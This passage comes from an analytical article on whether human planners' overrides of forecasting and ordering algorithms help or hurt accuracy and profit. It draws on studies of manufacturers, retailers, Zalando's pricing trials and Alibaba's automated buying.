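| Batteries | 105 | 100 | 0% | 5% | −5 |
| **Average** | | | **11.25%** | **11%** | **+0.25** |

Two of the changes removed most of a large error, but a bad guess about crisps cancelled out most of that improvement, leaving a gain of a quarter of a percentage point, which is hardly worth the planner's time. Researchers therefore sort changes by size and direction to see which kinds help.

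Companies can use the same calculation to evaluate the software. The usual benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. If the software is no more accurate than that, planners may get credit for fixing errors that better software wouldn't have made.

### Raising forecasts and lowering them

Much of the later research starts from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which used more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies: a national retailer and manufacturers of medicines, food and household cleaning products. In three of the four companies, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it.

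The software at these companies mostly used simple methods to extrapolate from past sales, so its forecasts did not account for upcoming promotions. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to agree on changes to the forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the medicines company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. The food manufacturer changed more than 90% of its forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and changed only about 8%.

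A working paper on the same companies, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the errors before and after planners' changes:

| | Forecasts | Mean error, system | Mean error, planner | Median error, system | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
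| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast helped everywhere. When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the mean error rose sharply, although the median error fell slightly. Most likely, many of the raised forecasts improved a little while a minority became much worse.

Percentage errors exaggerate this difference, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by 300%. Counting how often planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction avoids the problem. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of decreases went the wrong way, a fairly small gap. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%.

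The size of the change made a clearer difference. The researchers split the changes at the median size for each company and direction. The manufacturers' larger increases went in the right direction 74% of the time and their smaller ones 55%, little better than chance. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin argue that large changes take courage, so planners make them only when they have good information. Small changes are often tweaks to show that the planner is still doing their job, or hedges based on a rumour. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then let the later ones pass as they tire.

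Fildes and Goodwin blame the bad increases on planners' optimism, especially about promotions, and say that colleagues in sales and marketing encourage it. Among the manufacturers' increases that followed a wrong-direction change, 43% were also wrong. This counts against another explanation they considered, that planners had expected the right effect too early, as when a promotion raised sales a month later than planned. If that were the cause, planners would rarely have made wrong-direction changes in two periods in a row.

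Across all the forecasts that the manufacturers changed, the mean error fell by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that the gain would have been over 20 points if these companies had allowed planners only to lower forecasts. That figure matches the average gain on the lowered forecasts alone, 20.3 points. Averaged over all the changed forecasts, with the raised ones left as the system made them, the gain would be about 9 points. That would still be more than double what the companies achieved, but in practice no company could forbid its planners to raise a forecast before a promotion.

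The retailer's results look very poor partly because its forecasters and its software were estimating different things. Fildes and Goodwin learned that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If the system forecast 500 units, a forecaster might enter 550 to avoid running out. That is too high as a forecast of likely sales, but it may be a sensible amount of stock. The retailer called both numbers "forecasts", so another manager could take the 550 as expected sales and add a further reserve.

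People seem to confuse forecasts with orders even when told not to. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) report a laboratory experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. A high target for keeping products in stock led participants to forecast too much demand, particularly during promotions.

The retailer's software was also weak. For the forecasts that planners lowered, the naive forecast, which copies the previous week's sales, had a mean error of 24.5%, compared with 40.9% for the software and 28.5% for the planners. The planners added a lot of value by the usual measure, but the naive forecast was more accurate still.

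### Forecasts that already include the weather

A planner has less to add when the software already uses weather, holidays and discounts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied such a system at a large European grocer. Their data cover 30 million forecasts for 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. On average, planners' changes didn't improve accuracy.

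Planners changed about 1.5 million forecasts, roughly 5% of the total, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the logistics university where two of the researchers worked. Only half of the changes improved the forecast. Price, freshness and discounts most influenced which forecasts planners changed. For example, planners paid more attention to expensive products.

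As in the older study, accuracy depended on the direction of the change. Large increases, such as doubling the system's number, were more common than large decreases but generally less accurate. The increases were often inaccurate partly because planners raised forecasts for good weather or discounts that the system had already included.

At the grocer, the size of a change was therefore a poor guide to its quality. In the four older companies, a large increase often meant that the planner knew about a promotion that wasn't in the software's data. The grocer's software already had data on the discount, so a large increase could mean that the planner didn't realise this.

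Some planners still had private information. Hoberg told KLU that when planners know about local events, competitors' actions or other things the system can't see, the chance of improving the forecast rises above 70%. The planner in the festival example would be in this group. The researchers recommend that software providers explain to planners how the system makes its forecasts.

More recent work has not strengthened the case for planners' changes. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies with the same method. Changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of SKUs. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while decreases, especially large ones, usually helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed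 to react to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting demand. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) say that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. That error may be due to chance, and correcting for it would then add an error to the next forecast.

Results vary widely around the average. Fahimnia and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of this analysis, improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets. These figures apparently refer to the share of SKUs whose forecasts improved. A company can't assume that its planners are close to the average, but if it has kept the three numbers, it can easily check.

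Software can correct planners' changes if their errors are consistent. Suppose a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been. The company could automatically halve the next one, so a change from 100 to 140 would become 120. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets tested a procedure for removing bias from planners' forecasts and found that it improved them. However, planners may notice any such correction and start entering 180 to get 140.

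Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study of about 575,000 observations on whether planners treat AI forecasts differently from those made with older methods.

### Do people help more with new products or old ones?

Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether people help most when the software has little data. A new product, for example, has no sales history, but a person may remember how a similar one sold.

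*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment at a multinational consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The company randomly assigned each of 1,888 SKUs to one of three forecasting methods for 50 weeks. For 873 SKUs, the software worked alone. For 746, people could intervene at the two main steps of a six-step process, where they reviewed how demand divided between regions and how much weight to give the customer's own forecast. For the remaining 269, people took part in all six steps. The 15 forecasters on the team each had more than four years' experience.

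The researchers counted a product as uncertain if it had been on sale for less than six months. They measured errors for forecasts 2 and 13 weeks ahead. In their results, shown below, an error of 1.00 means the forecast missed by an amount equal to actual demand.

| Products and horizon | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
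| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Full human involvement halved the 13-week error for established products but more than doubled both errors for new ones. Revilla and colleagues conclude that human involvement helps most when the forecast horizon is long and uncertainty is low. They suggest that forecasters can recognise an unusual change in a long sales history but mistake noise for patterns when the history is short.

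For new products, the table shows worse forecasts only when people were involved at all six steps. Involving them at just two steps made no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could explain the gaps. For established products at 2 weeks, involving people at two steps was clearly the best option, and involving them at all six was no better than leaving the software alone.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers analysed only the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made demand unusual. About 27% of the SKUs were new, so if the company spread them evenly, only around 70 new products went through the full human process. Oddly, the software's 13-week forecasts were worse for established products than for new ones, which left people more to correct.

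The other study, sponsored by CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, looked at a car-parts retailer. The researchers describe it in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop has room for only about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it. The researchers report that managers' judgement was more valuable for new parts and parts with volatile demand, because the managers were better than the model at anticipating changes in the chance of a sale.

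That finding only identifies where overrides worked relatively well. In the product category studied, managers overrode about 48% of recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, so roughly four in five overrides were probably mistakes. In about 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they might have improved.

Managers also did not focus their overrides much on the parts where they had an advantage. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old part. A manager who overrode 48% of recommendations for five-year-old parts would therefore override about 50% for new ones.

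Revilla and colleagues measured how far a forecast was from actual demand, while the car-parts study judged decisions about whether to stock a part at all. A person can forecast demand poorly and still make good stocking decisions. Suppose a part is worth stocking if it will sell at least 3 times a year. The model predicts 2 sales, a manager predicts 12, and customers buy 5. The manager's forecast is off by 7 and the model's by 3, but only the manager's forecast leads to the correct decision to stock the part.

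The studies also differ in how the cases were chosen. In the Chinese experiment, the company assigned products at random, so forecasters had to work on new products even if they knew nothing about them. The car-parts managers chose which recommendations to override. People who do badly when they have to review every new product could still do well when they pick out the few they know about.

On balance, the experiment gives a good reason not to put every new product through a long human review. But the car-parts study suggests that a planner with real knowledge of a new product can help, and the experiment doesn't show that such a planner should hold back their view.

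The car-parts study also shows that lowering a recommendation isn't always the safer choice. The retailer's managers deal with both company-owned and independent shops, and the independent owners worry more about cash and tend to see the model as a sales ploy. Managers were no more likely to override recommendations for the independent shops, but 37% of those overrides were reductions, compared with 7% for company-owned shops. The reductions often removed parts that would probably have sold. In the forecasting studies, planners were under pressure to be optimistic, so a decrease may have reflected real information. The retailer's managers faced pressure to stock less, and often lowered recommendations as a concession to a shop owner.

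### When managers change the order itself

Output overrides are common, but far fewer studies look at them. *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016) examined spare parts at the European logistics arm of an electronics manufacturer. The company used order-up-to (OUT) levels, so if the level for a part was 100 and the company had 70, it ordered 30. Software calculated the levels each month, and four people in the logistics department could change them.

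The data covered about 1,800 SKUs and more than 4,400 changes. To assess the changes, the researchers simulated the stock the company would have held with and without them. They could do this for only 407 SKUs because the others lacked eight consecutive months of order records.

The changes made little difference. For the more important parts, they cut the value of stock by 0.6% under one ordering rule, with no loss of service. Under another rule, stock fell by 3.2%, but the share of months without a shortage fell from 92.4% to 90.5%. The researchers had no data on what a shortage costs, so they couldn't say whether the saving was worth the extra shortages. For the less important parts, the changes raised the value of stock by up to 1% and improved service slightly. Syntetos and colleagues call the overall benefit a modest advantage, and it might well disappear once the company counted the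 managers' time.

The effect may be small partly because the company kept so much stock. When managers changed a stock level, they consulted a second formula, which multiplied average weekly demand by 19 or 23, including 8 or 12 weeks of safety stock. With that much in reserve, raising or lowering the level by a fifth will rarely affect whether a customer gets a part.

Lowering the level worked better than raising it, as in the forecasting studies. Unlike in those studies, small and medium changes did better than large ones. Syntetos and colleagues interpret the small changes as successful fine-tuning. Their comparison is rougher than those in the forecasting studies because they had to average all the changes to each part and then compare groups of parts.

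Managers could write down a reason for each change, and the parts for which they explained at least three-quarters of the changes had the best balance of stock and service. Writing a reason may make managers think harder, or they may write one when they already have a good one, in which case requiring reasons would achieve little. By far the most common reason was that demand was rising or falling, but when the researchers checked this against the previous 24 weeks of sales, it was wrong in more than a fifth of cases.

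Convenience stores make the same decision more often and on a smaller scale. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that introduced order recommendations in some shops but not others. The algorithm was a basic moving average, which forecasts sales by averaging recent sales. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and sales and revenue didn't fall. Managers also spent 36.5% less time each day on ordering.

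Managers often ordered popular items earlier than the system recommended, or in larger quantities. In interviews, they said that they expected demand to rise and that the system's forecast did not yet reflect this. This is plausible for a moving average, which reacts late to changes. If a drink sells 40 bottles a day for six days and then 60 on the seventh, a seven-day average rises only to about 43. For slow-moving items, managers were more likely to delay an order because they worried about being left with too much stock.

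Li and colleagues see these overrides as a useful complement to a simple algorithm. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that managers delayed orders, rushed them and inflated quantities, but attributes this to behavioural biases. Managers followed the algorithm least when it was most precise, and tended to follow it when demand was erratic and it did badly, which is when their own judgement would have been most valuable. The abstract calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that people trust themselves on easy tasks and rely on the system for hard ones.

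The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the experiment's main result can't settle the matter because it compares shops that had recommendations and overrides with shops that had neither. No shop had to follow every recommendation, so the improvement under full automation could have been larger or smaller than 2.9%.

### Chosen cases and uncounted costs

The biggest weakness of company records is that planners choose which cases to change. A planner who changes only the forecasts they know something about will have an excellent record. If the company asks for ten times as many changes in response, the planner will know much less about most of the new cases, and the old record won't predict how those changes turn out.

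Records of changed forecasts also leave out the changes that planners should have made. At the manufacturers in the 2006 working paper, the forecasts that planners left alone had a median error of 13.6% but a mean error of 60.5%, compared with a mean of 37.5% for the naive forecast on the same products. Most of these forecasts were evidently fine, but a few were so bad that planners could have spotted them by checking last month's sales. Forecast value added counts these misses only if the company calculates it over every forecast, and then the planners' effect can look tiny. If planners change 5% of forecasts and improve those by 10 percentage points, the overall average improves by half a point.

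Some of the apparent advantage of decreases may also come from how researchers measure accuracy. They usually compare forecasts with sales, and sales can't exceed the stock on the shelf. Suppose the system forecasts 100 bottles, a planner lowers this to 80 and the shop orders 80. If customers want 100, the shop sells 80 and runs out. In the records, the planner's forecast is perfect and the system's is 25% too high. A wrong increase does show up in the records, because the extra bottles go unsold. The effect is probably smaller at manufacturers and shops that hold large reserves.

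A more accurate forecast doesn't always change what a company does. If a drink ships in cases of 30, a shop will order four cases whether it needs 92 bottles or 110, so a planner who correctly raises the forecast from 92 to 110 doesn't change the order.

Accuracy and profit can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a planner improves the forecasts for nine cheap products by 10 percentage points each and worsens the forecast for one expensive product by 40. The average improves by 5 points. If each of the nine improvements saves $5 and the one mistake costs $200, the company is $155 worse off. Conversely, the retailer that entered 550 instead of 500 may have had worse forecasts but fewer empty shelves. A company therefore can't tell from forecast errors alone whether overrides increase profit. The large field experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*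 examined their effect on profit.

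## Trials in which overrides were obeyed or ignored at random

A company can learn what its rejected recommendations would have earned by carrying out some of them. Planners make their changes as usual, but the company applies only a random selection of those changes. Researchers have run such trials on car parts and on fashion, and measured the results in profit.

### Letting chance choose

Suppose planners change 1,000 orders, and for each one a computer picks at random, with equal probability, whether the company places the planner's order or the system's. If the planners' orders earn $52 on average and the system's earn $50, the changes were worth about $2 each.

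Obeying or ignoring overrides at random avoids the biggest weakness of company records, because planners picked the orders in both the obeyed and ignored halves. Changes are assigned regardless of how good they are, so both halves should contain about the same mix of well-informed changes and bad guesses. The company learns only the average effect of all the changes, or of a large enough group of them, such as changes to new products.

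The comparison can be misleading if planners know that half their overrides are ignored at random, because they may then take less care in making them.

Products can also affect each other. If a planner's larger order fills the truck, the system's order for another product has to wait. The planners' half then looks better partly because it delayed orders in the system's half, and a company that let planners change every order would gain less than the difference measured in the trial.

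### Parts that buyers refused to remove

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a car-parts retailer. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account from Kushwaha's university, George Mason, describes the retailer's stocking problem. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model. Many parts sit on the shelf for a long time, because stock in this industry turns over only about once a year. But a customer with a broken-down car won't wait for a back order, so a shop without the part loses the sale.

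The retailer built a tool that flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular shops. It forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. Buyers could reject the removals, and they rejected more than half. The retailer wanted to know whether the buyers did this out of pride or because they had information the software lacked.

The trial ran for 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. The main analysis covered about 4,400 parts that the tool had flagged in at least 30 shops, because a part flagged in only a few shops offers too little to compare. For each of these parts, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the shops, picked at random, and followed the buyers in the rest. It picked the shops separately for each part, so a shop could lose one part that a buyer wanted to keep and still stock another.

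Overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. Since no shop followed only the buyers or only the tool, this is presumably the profit on the flagged parts, not of whole shops.

According to George Mason University, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market. The overall figure was negative because the vast majority of products were mature or in decline, and overrides on those lost money.

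The gain on new (growth-stage) products is also more certain than the overall loss. The gain was statistically significant at the 1% level in every robustness check, while the loss reached only the 10% level in most of them. If overrides made no difference, a result would reach the 10% level by chance one time in ten.

An invented example shows how much a retailer could gain by treating new and old parts differently. Suppose the tool's decisions would earn $100, $5 of it from new parts, and following every override would earn $94.23. With overrides, new parts earn 23% more, or $6.15, so older parts earn $88.08 instead of $95. A retailer that followed overrides only on new parts would earn $6.15 + $95 = $101.15, which is only about 1% more than full automation but over 7% more than following every override.

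Buyers may do better than the tool on new parts because suppliers can tell them which ones are failing. While a car is under warranty, its owner has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts directly from the manufacturer. A manufacturer such as Bosch therefore knows which parts are failing well before an independent retailer sells any. In interviews, buyers said they often talk to suppliers about this. The tool had no access to those conversations, and a new part has no sales history for it to use instead.

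### Forecasts that merchants changed first

In the trial by Kesavan and colleagues, merchants (who do the same job as the buyers above) changed the demand forecast, and the algorithm then made the decision. The trial covered 24 merchants and 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers. The algorithm used the merchants' forecast for some products and its own for others. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that overall profit was 4.92% higher with the merchants' adjustments than under full automation.

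The trial seems to have randomized whole products, so a brake pad in the automated group was automated in every shop. In the statistical analysis, the treatment label varies only from product to product, and the check that the two groups were alike compares the products' margins, stock and suppliers. The analysis has 454,252 rows, one for each product in each shop, but these contain much less independent evidence than that number suggests, because one merchant's forecast affects a product in many shops at once. Randomizing by product also means that adjusted and automated products competed for the same shelves, so the 4.92% could include some gain taken from the automated products. This risk is limited because merchants' adjustments averaged close to zero, so they didn't raise stock overall.

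The algorithm apparently decided which shops should start or stop stocking a product. On average, a product entered 5.22 shops and left 20.78, a total of 26, which matches the number of rows in the data divided by the number of products. Most of these decisions involved very slow sellers. When Kesavan and colleagues left out the cases with no sales, 45,775 rows remained, about a tenth of the total. Adjustments still raised profit in that smaller sample. They also did so when the researchers removed the most extreme 2% of results and when they assumed higher or lower costs of holding stock.

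### Where the profit came from

Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by gross margin, here meaning the previous year's unit sales times the profit per unit. A cheap oil filter that sells in large numbers can therefore rank above an expensive gearbox. The table shows the effect of the merchants' adjustments in standard deviations, which measure how much profit varies between products.

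| Products by gross margin | Share of all gross margin | Effect of adjustments on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 61.68% | +0.495 |
| 2nd | 20.97% | +0.233 |
| 3rd | 8.49% | +0.071 |
| 4th | 3.65% | +0.018 |
| 5th | 1.18% | +0.002 |
| 6th | 1.32% | −0.003 |
| 7th | 1.49% | −0.041 |
| 8th | 0.68% | −0.026 |
| 9th | 0.36% | −0.006 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.18% | +0.004 |

The highest tenth accounted for 66.2% of the net gain, and the top three tenths accounted for 106.8%. The total exceeds 100% because adjustments lowered profit in lower tenths. The losses in the 7th and 8th tenths are statistically significant, the loss in the 9th is borderline, and the effects in the 4th, 5th, 6th and lowest tenths are too small to distinguish from zero.

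The top tenth of products supplied 66% of the gain, mostly because they earned 62% of the gross margin. Their gain per dollar of margin was roughly average, which gives little reason to think merchants were far more skilled with them. The main difference was among the bottom products, where merchants' changes stopped helping.

Merchants kept making overrides, though. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82% of those in the top half by margin and 79% of those in the bottom half. The changes averaged 17% in the top half and 13% in the bottom half. If merchants concentrated on the products that mattered most, they did so almost entirely by making larger changes to those forecasts rather than by changing fewer of the others.

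Per product, merchants' adjustments helped new products the most. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage. For these, the automated forecasts had a mean squared error of 5.98, compared with 2.35 where merchants adjusted them, which is about 61% lower. For established products, the errors were 2.26 and 2.25. In an analysis that considered product age, margin and supplier size together, being new added about ten times as much to the profit gain as having a large supplier.

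Adjustments also raised profit more for products from large suppliers. Seventeen large suppliers provided about half of the products, and 79 small ones provided the rest. This fits the explanation that buyers learn about demand from manufacturers, since a large supplier sees more of the market and a merchant has fewer large suppliers to call. Kesavan and colleagues group all these results under motivation, opportunity and ability: a merchant has more reason to take care with a high-margin product, more room to improve a forecast based on little history, and better information from a large supplier.

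### When accuracy and profit part ways

Adjustments earned the retailer more on large suppliers' products than on small suppliers', but forecast errors alone would have given a manager no reason to treat the two differently. For large suppliers' products, squared error was 1.64 without adjustments and 1.49 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For small suppliers' products, it was 3.12 without adjustments and 3.04 with them.

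For established products, merchants' adjustments left overall accuracy almost unchanged. They seem to have improved forecasts for the half with higher margins and worsened them by about the same amount for the half with lower margins. These changes cancel out in the average error but not in profit, because the top half of all products earned 96% of the gross margin. The improvement in accuracy is significant only at the 10% level and the deterioration isn't significant even at that level, but the rise in profit on the higher-margin half is clear.

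### Do planners help with inputs and harm with outputs?

One possible explanation for the two trials' results is that a planner may know that demand for a part will rise but be bad at working out which shops should stock it. An input adjustment leaves that calculation to the algorithm, while an output override replaces the algorithm's calculation with the planner's poorer one.

Some laboratory experiments have had similar results. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in the journal *Management Science*, summarises eight experiments by Flicker (2025). A method that corrected managers' forecasts for bias and calculated orders from the corrected forecasts did better than both the managers' own orders and an algorithm that did not use their forecasts.

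However, the two car-parts trials differed in much more than the point at which planners stepped in.

| | Removal trial | Forecast trial |
|---|---|---|
| What planners changed | The decision to remove a part from a shop | The forecast that the algorithm used |
| Direction of a change | Keep the part | Up or down |
| What chance selected | Shops, separately for each part | Whole products |
| Products | Parts flagged as underperforming | Parts entering some shops and leaving others |
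| Overall effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Effect for new products | More than +23% | Larger gain than for established products |

The products involved may explain much of the difference. In the forecast trial, the gain came from high-earning parts, while adjustments to many low-earning ones had no effect or lost money. The removal tool targeted low-earning parts. A planner whose overrides help with strong products and do harm with weak ones could produce both results without being any better at overriding inputs than outputs. The products can't explain all of the difference, because a part that sells well nationally may still underperform in a particular shop, so the tool could flag good products too.

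Buyers in the removal trial could overrule the tool only by keeping stock. If they were too reluctant to give up on a part, every such mistake counted against them, but they had no chance to show good judgement by removing a part that the tool would have kept.

The algorithms also performed different tasks, and the retailer may have improved its software between the trials. The trials probably also took place at different times. George Mason University wrote that Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments with the same retailer, so the forecast trial may have taken place there a few years later. If so, the merchants may have learned from the removal trial, which would explain some of their better result.

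In the removal trial, buyers' output overrides on new products raised profit by more than 23%, which contradicts the strict version of the explanation, that output overrides do harm. In the forecast trial, some input adjustments lowered profit.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Two trials in another industry, at the large European online fashion retailer Zalando, give more reason for doubt (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the discount with a larger one, which is an output override.

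Before the trials, the researchers used Zalando's software to rank the managers' overrides by how the predicted profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. To limit the risk to the business, they began with the lowest-ranked half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked a random selection of these overrides for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Profit on the products with blocked overrides rose by 237%.

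The company then tried blocking every override on a random selection of products from its whole range. This trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Managers had changed about 7% of the prices. Blocking those changes had no significant effect on profit overall, but it cut profit by 32% where the overrides ranked in the better half. Profit rose by about 10% where they ranked in the worse half, though chance could explain that rise.

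Half of the output overrides at Zalando were therefore valuable, and software could roughly identify which ones in advance. This success is surprising because the ranking relied on predictions from the same kind of software that the managers were overruling. When a manager overrides a plan because of information the software lacks, the software should often predict a poor result. An equivalent ranking of replenishment orders would probably put the festival order near the bottom.

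The 237% gain is easy to misread because profit on these heavily discounted products was small, and negative in one group, so a modest sum in euros becomes a large percentage. The trial also lasted only two weeks, which is a short time in fashion. When Zalando blocked all overrides, it sold 39% fewer items of the products concerned. Managers often cut prices because they see too much stock building up, and clothes that don't sell this month may need an even bigger discount later. The managers' overrides might well have done better in a longer trial.

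Huelden and colleagues suggest that the bad overrides did badly partly because a manager gives a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets each country's discount separately. A manager may be right that a coat is going out of fashion in Germany and still lose money by discounting it in Sweden too.

Car-parts buyers may have faced a similar problem. A supplier can tell a buyer that a part is failing more often, but not which of the retailer's shops will sell it. According to George Mason University, Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest that the retailer let buyers choose which products to stock and let the algorithm decide which shops get them. Adjusting a national forecast divides the work in much the same way. On this view, planners do better when they make decisions at the level where they have information, and adjusting an input helps mainly because planners often do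 it at that level.

### A trial that could separate the causes

A retailer could settle much of this with one trial. For each product, a merchant would enter a forecast and then list the shops that should stock it. This would give three possible plans: one that the algorithm computes from the system's forecast, one that it computes from the merchant's forecast, and the merchant's own list. The retailer would then pick one at random to carry out. The company, merchants, software and period would be the same for all three, and merchants could add shops as well as keep them.

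If, for products of the same age and margin, the merchant's forecast did better than the system's but the merchant's list did worse, the explanation about inputs and outputs would hold. If both of the merchant's plans did better on new and high-margin products and worse on the rest, the kind of product would matter more. If the merchant's list did as well as the merchant's forecast throughout, something else must have caused the difference between the earlier trials, such as the software or the one-way choice that buyers had.

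Asking for both a forecast and a list could change the answers, because writing down a forecast may make a merchant think harder about the shops. The retailer could check this by asking for only the list for some products. It should also keep related parts, such as brake pads and discs, in the same group, so that a shortage of one part in one group doesn't distort sales of the other part in another. Zalando did something similar by assigning clusters of similar clothes together.

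The number of new products would be the main limit on the trial's precision. The forecast trial had 521, which would leave about 174 in each of three groups. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many products, so the retailer would have to run the trial for longer or include every new part it launches.

### Reviewing a third of the products

A company can use the results without waiting for such a trial. If the merchants in the forecast trial had reviewed only the top 30% of products by margin and left the rest to the algorithm, they would have reviewed 5,243 products and, on the trial's figures, achieved 106.8% of the net gain. If they had reviewed only the top 20%, or 3,495 products, they would have achieved 97.3%.

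A rule based on margin alone relies on last year's sales, so it could skip new products, which have few or no past sales and are where merchants have the most to add. Including all 521 growth-stage products fixes this with little extra work. Some of them are already in the top three tenths, so the review would cover at most 5,764 products, or 33% of the range.

At 2 minutes a product and $40 an hour, reviewing the whole range costs about $23,300 each time. Reviewing 5,764 products costs about $7,700, which saves roughly $15,600 and 390 hours. The Zalando results suggest screening overrides after planners make them. This would save none of that time, because managers would still have to review every product, but it could catch a bad change to an important product that a rule based on margin and age would let through. A company could use both the rule and the screening.

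The 106.8% is probably slightly too high, because it comes from choosing the best groups after seeing the results, and the next set of products won't repeat those results exactly. The effect in the highest tenth is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Still, the gains fall steadily from the highest tenth to the third, and those three tenths earn 91% of the gross margin, so even a large error further down the list would cost little.

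Merchants might also behave differently under the new rule. With two-thirds of the list gone, they could spend 6 minutes on each remaining product instead of 2, and perhaps phone the supplier. Or they could use the time to change more forecasts that were already fine.

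## Companies that made the algorithm's decision final

The car-parts retailer and Zalando ignored some overrides for a limited period to measure their value. Alibaba and Amazon made a lasting change, taking the power to override away from many of their buyers or making it hard to use. Their experience covers far more products than any trial but is harder to interpret, because a company that automates most of its orders leaves few comparable ones for people to decide.

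### Alibaba's buyers against final orders

Tmall Mart, a shopping site owned by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, buys goods from suppliers and keeps them in regional warehouses. Its buyers traditionally saw an algorithm's recommended orders and could ignore them. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new system in which the algorithm's order is final. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, so the company was largely assessing its own system.

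The fourth, Linwei Xin, worked at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The school's article on the study, *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, describes a competition between buyers and algorithms at Tmall that ran from August 2020 to November 2021. The competition extended a test that the researchers had begun in April 2020 at the Shanghai location of Freshippo, Alibaba's supermarket chain.

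The algorithms' orders led to fewer stockouts than the buyers' orders and also kept less stock on hand. Ordering more of everything reduces stockouts but increases stock, and ordering less does the reverse, so an improvement in both is a good sign. Chicago Booth doesn't give a figure for either.

Chicago Booth also doesn't explain how Alibaba divided products between the algorithms and the human buyers, which could change what the result means. If the algorithms mostly managed toilet brushes and the buyers mostly managed toilet paper, the buyers' products would have sold out first in a lockdown no matter who ordered them. Random assignment would rule this out, but by the end of the study the assignment was not random, because algorithms managed all the slow-moving products.

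Even with comparable products, the override might not explain the whole difference. If buyers saw the same recommendations that the algorithms carried out, the buyers' changes made the results worse. But if buyers saw recommendations from older software, the algorithms may have produced better results partly because they were newer.

### Why a larger order can empty the shelf

When Chinese cities locked down intermittently during the pandemic, Alibaba's buyers placed larger orders. Their products still sold out more often than those the algorithms managed. According to Xin, this happened because many retailers wanted extra stock at the same time, so large orders took longer to arrive.

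Alibaba's first algorithm in the competition used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many decisions, often in a simulation, and learns to favour those that score well. It drew on data such as page views and social media trends. The next version also estimated how a supplier's lead time and fill rate (the share of an order that the supplier delivers) change with the size of the order. In Xin's example, an order twice the normal size might take 30% longer to arrive and reduce the fill rate by 20%.

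Liu and colleagues combined this with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to what the other has done so far. The best order therefore depends on how the supplier has been responding, so the algorithm's orders can change when a lockdown changes those responses.

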